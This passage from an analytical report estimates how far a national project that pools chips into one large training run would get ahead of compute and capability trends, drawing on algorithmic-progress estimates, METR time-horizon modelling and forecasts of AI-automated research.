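Berg and Ho compare their estimate with an earlier Epoch AI projection, which they summarize as fourfold annual growth until a run reaches 3e29 FLOP at the end of the decade. Starting from Grok 3, that growth rate reaches 3e29 FLOP in late 2029, so a run of that size at the end of 2027 would be two years ahead of trend. Berg and Ho give 3e29 FLOP as the result of their sales calculation, but its assumptions support only 1.9e29. They also describe the budget calculation's 1.2e29 FLOP as "around 2 years ahead of schedule", although it would be 1.2 years ahead on the same trend.

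The lead would be longer measured against the earlier projection. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. At the paper's growth rate, training runs would reach 2e29 FLOP in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the project's run. But seven months after Llama, xAI released Grok 3, which used ten times as much compute. If the trend starts from Grok 3 instead, it reaches 2e29 FLOP about a year earlier.

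Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would put a run one year ahead of trend, which is close to what the formula gives. Multiplying the size of the largest run by 4 to 5 puts it 1.0 to 1.2 years ahead at fourfold annual growth and 0.9 to 1.0 years ahead at fivefold.

### Reasons to expect slower private growth

If the trend is slower, the same run would be more years ahead of it. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that private compute growth would slow because larger investments take longer to pay off. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute at the time, and its spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expected it around 2035, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time.

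The delay comes to five years because the added lead times accumulate. Edelman and Ho think investors will expand in stages, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. Going from $15 billion to nearly $1 trillion takes five increases of 2.2-fold. In a simplified reconstruction where investors wait out the longer lead time at every stage, the added delays are roughly 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years, or 5.1 in total. The result depends heavily on investors waiting. If a tenfold increase added only four months, which Edelman and Ho allow for, the total delay would be less than two years.

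A government that didn't need a commercial return wouldn't have to wait, though it would still need time to build. If private growth that would otherwise take five years took ten, ln g would halve, and the same k would put the run twice as many years ahead of trend.

However, Edelman and Ho's argument is mainly about the compute a company owns. They thought developers could keep making training runs five times larger each year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

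Growth in training compute could also slow because runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that longer training times accounted for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the 1.4-fold annual increase in training time, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts annual growth at 3.2-fold if run length stays fixed, and assumes a limit of one year, which runs would reach around March 2029. In either case, most of the slowdown would come after 2027, and developers could offset some of it by using more chips.

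Nesov expects a much sharper slowdown. In *Slowdown After 2028* he calculates that the computing power of leading training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost was growing 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks investors won't pay unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once spending stops growing, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as better chips provide more of it for the same money.

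Nesov's 2028 system could do a 16-bit training run of about 5e28 FLOP, or 1e29 FLOP in FP8. If the FP8 run finished at the end of 2028 and growth then slowed to 1.4-fold a year, private developers would reach 2e29 FLOP in early 2031, three years after the national project.

One reader of Nesov's post estimated later growth at 1.56-fold a year, because factories would still make more chips each year. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make data centers 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would amount to less than three years of growth at the slower rate. The disagreement matters much more for forecasts of the 2030s than of 2027, since both sides expect fast growth for a few more years.

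### If private runs keep growing

The opposite view is that companies will soon reach this scale without a government project. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year through 2030, and found that companies had already committed to the investment needed up to 2028. Individual training runs also use so little of the world's installed AI compute that they could grow faster than the number of chips for years.

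The largest run could take a much larger share of the world's compute, but only up to a limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that one run could use at most 26%. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fourfold, the run's share would rise from 2.5% in September 2025 to 26% around September 2030. If the run grows fivefold a year instead, it would reach 26% in early 2029. On these assumptions, private developers could stay on trend past the end of 2027 without using an unusual share of the world's chips.

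A developer could also get ahead of the trend without a national project. OpenAI might have 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If it used half of them for a 100-day run under Berg and Ho's settings, the run would reach about 7e28 FLOP. The national project's run would be less than three times as large, which is a lead of about nine months if training compute grows fourfold a year. If OpenAI used all its chips, the lead would be only three months.

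OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use every chip for training, so the three-month case is very unlikely. Still, it shows that much of the project's lead comes from putting an unusually large share of chips into one run. A company that saw the project coming and feared falling behind might do the same.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's models fell behind the growth trend, then partly caught up. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Fivefold annual growth since GPT-4 gives the same figure for GPT-5's release in August 2025. Instead, OpenAI relied on new post-training techniques and probably used less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

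According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New post-training techniques then let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. Applying these techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken time and experiments that OpenAI couldn't spare.

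Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. A baseline drawn from the best models would therefore have grown much more slowly than one drawn from the largest runs.

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Developers had been increasing post-training compute very quickly from a small base, and once it matched pre-training compute, they could no longer increase it that fast without increasing the whole budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's statements support that prediction. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest-ever training run, on more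 than 100,000 chips.

OpenAI hasn't published the run's total compute, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, the chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation. If they were GB200s and ran for 100 days in FP8 at 40% utilization, the total is:

100,000 × 2.53 × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6 s ≈ 1.7e27 FLOP

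Astra used more than three times Grok 4's training compute and about 80 times GPT-4's. But if training compute had grown fourfold a year since Grok 3, the largest run would have reached 3.4e27 FLOP by September 2026, and at fivefold a year it would have reached 4.8e27. If Astra was the largest run of its time, growth since Grok 3 had slowed to about 2.6-fold a year.

The estimate isn't enough to show that growth slowed. A 60-day run in a 16-bit format would have used only about 5e26 FLOP, while a 200-day run in FP8 would have matched the fourfold trend. Another company may also have done a larger run without disclosing it.

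If the trend starts from Astra instead of Grok 3, the lead of a 2e29 FLOP run increases to 2.1 years if training compute grows fourfold a year, or 1.6 years if it grows fivefold. If growth stays at 2.6-fold a year, the lead is more than three and a half years. Berg and Ho's estimate of two years therefore looks more reasonable in late 2026 than it did when they published it.

Spending shows little sign of the slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Edelman and Ho's starting figures. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers could evidently still raise money and get chips, so slower growth in single runs would mostly reflect how developers chose to use those resources.

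OpenAI could soon return to the trend. Nvidia's chief executive said there were plans to bring 400,000 chips online after Astra. If OpenAI used them the same way as Astra's chips, they would provide about 7e27 FLOP in 100 days. A model trained with that much compute and released by September 2027 would mean fourfold growth in training compute in a year.

On this evidence, fourfold growth from Astra is a reasonable baseline, and it puts the headline run about two years ahead of trend. But a project would more plausibly manage about 1e29 FLOP, which would be 1.6 years ahead, or only 1.1 years if measured from Grok 3.

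### One large jump or faster growth

A project can get years ahead of trend with a single large run or by making compute grow faster for a long time. Pooling the country's chips would produce a single jump. The largest run would have to grow about 37-fold in 2027 to get from the fourfold trend at the end of 2026 to 2e29 FLOP a year later. The project couldn't repeat that growth in 2028, because it could pool the chips only once.

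Faster growth adds to the lead gradually. If a policy raises annual growth from g to h, the lead after t years is:

years ahead = t × (ln h ÷ ln g − 1)

Raising annual growth from fourfold to fivefold adds about two months to the lead over trend each year. The lead reaches half a year after three years and takes ten years to match the 1.6 years that the headline run would gain at once. It keeps growing for as long as the faster growth lasts.

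An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year couldn't pay for faster growth for long. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that once leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029, about 13% of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. An Apollo-sized budget would make little difference at that scale, though a government could still help by financing chip factories that private investors considered too risky.

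### After 2027

How long the lead lasts depends on whether the government keeps the chips. If it returned them after 100 days, private developers would go back to roughly where they were, and if training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 3, they wouldn't match the project's run until 2029. They would also have lost more than three months of research they could have run on the chips the project used. The country would get its first 2e29 FLOP run 1.6 years early, but might get its first 4e29 FLOP run a few months late.

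If the project kept its chips, its runs could continue to grow, but more slowly than before. A reader of Nesov's post divided the expected growth in private runs, about 3.3-fold a year, into three parts: better chips (1.35-fold), more chips (1.65-fold) and a larger share of all chips going into the biggest run (1.5-fold). A national project would use up most of the third source of growth at once. If it already had more than half the country's chips, it couldn't double its share.

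The next table assumes that the project's later runs grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with the supply of chips, and that without a project, private runs would have grown fourfold a year, starting from Grok 3.

| End of year | Largest run without a project (FLOP) | Project's largest run (FLOP) | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.1e28 | 2.0e29 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 8.6e28 | 5.0e29 | 1.3 |
| 2029 | 3.4e29 | 1.3e30 | 0.9 |
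| 2030 | 1.4e30 | 3.1e30 | 0.6 |

By the end of 2030, the project would have lost more than half of its lead, even though its runs would have grown more than fifteenfold. Private developers would have reached the same scale by gradually using a larger share of the world's chips, whereas the project would have increased its share all at once in 2027.

The lead would last much longer if Nesov is right about funding. In 2028, the project's run would be about six times as large as the private one. If growth then slowed to 1.4-fold a year for everyone, private developers would need about five years to match that run.

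## How much a jump in compute would bring forward AI capabilities

A 2e29 FLOP training run, 1.6 years ahead of the compute trend, would probably produce a model about 10 months ahead of the capability trend. A 1e29 FLOP run is more plausible and would produce a model about seven months ahead. The lead in capability is smaller than the lead in compute because AI also improves through better methods, and a project that takes over this year's chips would still be using this year's methods. The lead in capability could be larger if the project kept the chips and used them for research, or if AI systems took over much of that research.

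### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the rate is 3.5-fold a year, a model that took 3.5e26 FLOP to train last year takes 1e26 this year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

Suppose the largest runs grow by a factor of g each year and algorithms improve by a factor of a, so that effective compute grows by g × a. If a project's run is k times as large as the trend but uses the same algorithms as everyone else's, then:

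years of capability gained = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln a)

With g = 4 and a = 3.5, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The headline run is about 9.4 times as large as the trend, which gives:

ln 9.4 ÷ (ln 4 + ln 3.5) = 2.24 ÷ 2.64 ≈ 0.85 years

Pooling alone, which makes the largest run 4 to 5 times bigger, would bring AI capabilities forward by six to seven months. Berg and Ho's two-year figure refers only to compute and would translate to about one year of capability progress. These conversions and the ones that follow are new calculations, not published forecasts.

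The formula works whether capability rises steeply or slowly with effective compute, because either way the project gets the model that the trend would have produced 10 months later. But the formula assumes that a tenfold gain from chips raises capability as much as a tenfold gain from algorithms, and some evidence suggests the two aren't interchangeable.

The lead also depends on the baseline. If the trend starts from GPT-6 Astra instead of Grok 3, the headline run is 13 months ahead in capability and the 1e29 FLOP run is 10 months ahead. Delays after the run would shorten the lead. If the project needs six more months before release, the headline run's 10-month lead under the Grok 3 baseline falls to between four and seven months, depending on whether the project can still add the newest methods during that time.

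### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from improvements that larger runs don't explain. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum review.

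Estimates that include post-training are often higher and less certain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated a rate of 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the researchers had few data points and call the method "quite unreliable". According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Ho also estimated tenfold for the whole training process in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

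At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found gains of only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are held fixed. That excludes gains from better balancing the two, so it is probably too low for a project that could choose both.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, 16- to 60-fold a year. This is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can copy the leader's methods and train on its model's outputs. A project with the largest training run in the world would have nobody to copy, so this rate doesn't apply to it.

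| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Gain from 2e29 FLOP | Gain from 1e29 FLOP, or from pooling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 14 months | 10 months |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 paper | 11 months | 7 months |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6-fold | top of the Safety Report's range | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7 months | 5 months |

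The faster algorithms improve, the less time a jump in compute saves, because the rest of the field would soon reach the same capability anyway. This can happen quickly. For example, the post-training techniques behind GPT-5 reduced pre-training compute tenfold, which is slightly more than the national project would gain from its entire jump.

### From compute to the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI capabilities, and their model can also estimate the effect of a speed-up. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

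The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithms × training compute)

yearly gain in algorithms ∝ algorithms^(1 − β) × experimental compute^λ

F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate (with both measured in logarithms). Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a developer splits its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. The growth rate of time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the second halves the first.

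The paper uses two trends to connect the equations to the data. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for research and development also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both trends are steady, F has to be a power law, so every doubling of effective compute multiplies time horizon by the same amount.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in time horizon across 30 data points. Adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data raised this to 94.9%. The fit is good over about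 four orders of magnitude of compute, but they don't consider it decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seem to level off slightly for the largest models.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

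The same model has an estimated slope of 0.454, so if a national project used 9.4 times the training compute with the same algorithms, its time horizon would be 9.4^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long. An AI system that could have done 10-hour tasks would be able to do 28-hour tasks. If time horizons double every seven months, this is 10 months of progress, which matches the result from the simple formula. The match isn't independent evidence, because the rate of 3.5-fold a year comes from the same slope.

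Time horizons have recently grown faster. According to METR, they increased about sixfold in the nine months after it published the measure, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, the 2.8-fold increase would be worth only about five months of progress. An increase of that size would also be hard to see in a single test, because the estimates are so uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

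A lasting rise in compute growth, unlike a single jump in compute, brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. If a policy raised compute growth from fourfold to fivefold a year and kept it there, time horizon would grow 16% faster. A milestone four years away would arrive about seven months early, and one eight years away about 13 months early.

### If experiments drive better algorithms

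The calculation so far holds algorithms fixed. Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as a result of experimental compute, which implies a larger gain for a project that keeps its chips. If the project also raised its experimental compute 9.4-fold and stayed that far above trend, its algorithms would improve faster until they too were 1.6 years ahead. Effective compute would then be about 70 times higher instead of nine, and capabilities would be the full 1.6 years ahead. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms would close half the gap to their new path within months.

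A project that commandeers chips for one 100-day run would slow algorithmic research, because it takes many of those chips away from experiments. If that research stopped completely for 100 days, the project would lose about seven weeks of its 10-month gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides separate evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Its experiments measured how much compute individual innovations save. In small models, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of about eightfold, far short of the 22,000-fold that Ho's 2024 paper implies over a decade. Two innovations account for most of the gap, and both save more compute as runs get larger. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that modern language models use. This switch made up 72% of the gain (measured in logarithms) at 2023 scale.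 The other is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests that much of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger runs.

Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme version of this idea to show why it matters. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with:

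capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only if the developer has enough compute to use them. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and developers already know methods that will work at a much larger scale. A project that multiplies T by 9.4 then gains 9.4² in capability, while the trend gains 4² each year, so the project brings capabilities forward by the full 1.6 years. If the known methods suit only the present scale, and A grows along with T, the project gains 9.4 instead of 9.4² and brings capabilities forward by 0.8 years. The gain therefore depends on whether developers already know good methods that they lack the compute to use. With so few trial runs, the project also might not find out which methods work until the full run has begun.

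### If researchers, data or time set the pace

People who think a shortage of researchers limits AI progress more than a shortage of chips expect extra chips to help less. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight in producing algorithmic progress and experimental compute about one-third. With those weights, a project that kept 9.4 times as much experimental compute would eventually double its algorithmic efficiency, and its lead would be about 13 months. The lead would be 10 months if the extra compute didn't improve algorithms at all, and 19 months if algorithmic progress depended on compute alone.

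Other forecasters choose very different weights. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa gives labor only 12 to 35% and compute the rest, and describes his parameters as educated guesses. Cunningham and colleagues report inconclusive results from an attempt to measure how easily one input can replace the other. They suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labor and compute to teams inside a lab, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

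Data could also limit the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning better filtering of text and more spending on data for post-training. If he is right, a project with nine times the compute but the same data would gain less than the formula implies. But developers can use compute to produce some of that data, and AI systems can help build new training tasks. In 2024, Ho and colleagues concluded more optimistically that most algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the data they have.

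Research also takes time that more chips can't eliminate, because researchers have to do trial runs one after another. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their equations ignore the delay between getting compute and deploying a better model. The omission hardly affects a forecast for 2035, but it matters a lot for a project with 12 months to use its chips.

### AI systems that do the research

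If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, an early lead might compound. A better model would find better algorithms, which would produce a still better model on the same chips. Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson defines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without more hardware, and gives it a 10 to 40% chance.

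The main objection is that research needs experiments and experiments need compute. Epoch AI put this in economic terms by treating research as production from two inputs, thinking and compute. In the version Davidson examines, the pace of research is:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the two inputs complement each other, and if compute is fixed, even unlimited thinking can raise the pace only up to a limit. That limit is about six times the starting pace at ρ = −0.4, a value Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing, and 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

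Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The economic studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding workers but not of having smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Davidson adds that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

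Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down as a result. This is Davidson's best reply to the possible objection that only experiments close to that size count, although it concerns human researchers and may not hold if AI systems produce ideas thousands of times faster.

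A national project could ease the compute bottleneck by pooling chips, because the ceiling in the equation above rises in proportion to compute. At ρ = −0.4, a project with five times as much research compute could reach 28 times the starting pace instead of six. Pooling would therefore help most in the situation Epoch AI describes, where thinking is plentiful and experiments are scarce, but only if the project spends its compute on experiments rather than on one enormous training run. The extra chips would also let the project run more AI researchers. Dean expects that a leading company in late 2027 could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed with 6% of its compute, though this depends on the very fast progress in the AI 2027 scenario.

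By 2026 AI systems were contributing to AI research, but the size of the contribution was hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collected much of the evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

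AI agents did much worse on a task with a clear human comparison. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The models made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues say the agents found cheap improvements at first and then mostly stalled after spending a few thousand dollars, while human work kept producing gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

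Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each one-point gain has to make research at least 15% more productive, or the acceleration fades. Even Anthropic's fourfold estimate, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, works out to only 9% per point.

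At 9%, each gain in capability leads to better algorithms that eventually add a further gain about 0.6 times as large. That further gain leads to another, 0.6² times as large as the first, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the first gain. The project's 10 months shouldn't be multiplied by 2.4, because the same feedback would speed up everyone else's progress. The calculation is also very rough. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's economists call it a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

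The bonus is much smaller in Kwa's model. On his assumptions, 9.4 times more compute turns an AI that could do half of AI research tasks into one that could do 63 to 82% of them. The same amount of human work would then accomplish 1.4 to 2.7 times as much. Because he gives labor a small weight, algorithms would improve only 3 to 42% faster, which over a year adds between a week and three months to the project's lead. His assumptions are deliberately conservative. For example, he leaves out the possibility that AI systems choose better research directions than people do.

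An intelligence explosion would make a 10-month lead much more valuable. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a project 10 months ahead has about nine times as much as its rival. At Davidson's figure of 100,000-fold a year, it would have about 18,000 times as much. A small lead in time could then become an overwhelming lead in capability, if the explosion started while the project was still ahead.

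### What happens to published timelines

A single run brings forward only the capabilities that the trend would have reached in about the following 10 months. It does little to bring forward a milestone expected in 2032 unless the project is still ahead then. If the project keeps its chips and its runs grow 2.5-fold a year, as in the projection above, its lead in capability falls from 10 months at the end of 2027 to about eight in 2028, six in 2029 and four in 2030.

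Kwa's baseline has effective compute growing 13-fold a year until 2029, so in his model too the headline jump would bring milestones forward by about ten and a half months, but only those close to the time of the training run. His median date for the automation of 99% of AI research is mid-2032, by which time most of the lead from that jump would have gone.

A lead could last longer if the rest of the field slowed down. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. If effective compute were only tripling each year, a ninefold advantage would amount to a two-year lead. But the national project would have to maintain that advantage into the 2030s, and it wouldn't under the projection above.

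Forecasts differ from each other by much more than any of these effects. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the date of full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model did. The table compares the national project with this revision and other changes in assumptions.

| Change | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|
| National project's run, for a milestone soon after it | 5 to 14 months earlier |
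| Diminishing returns near the top of Kwa's range | about 2 years later |
| AI Futures Project's revision of its own model | 3 to 5 years later |
| OpenAI's projected compute slowdown, for one-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years later |
| The same slowdown, at 80% reliability | 7 years later |
| One uncertain parameter in the AI Futures Model | anywhere from 2028 to 2050 |

The parameter in the last row sets how much harder each doubling of time horizon is than the one before. METR says there is little data on it. If a forecaster spread the probability of automated coding evenly from 2028 to 2050, shifting the whole forecast a year earlier would raise the chance of automated coding by any given date by less than five percentage points.

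Gaining a year matters much more to someone who expects the milestone soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. On that view, a model that a national project finished in December 2027 could be such a system, and a gain of 6 to 12 months would remove much of the time left to prepare.
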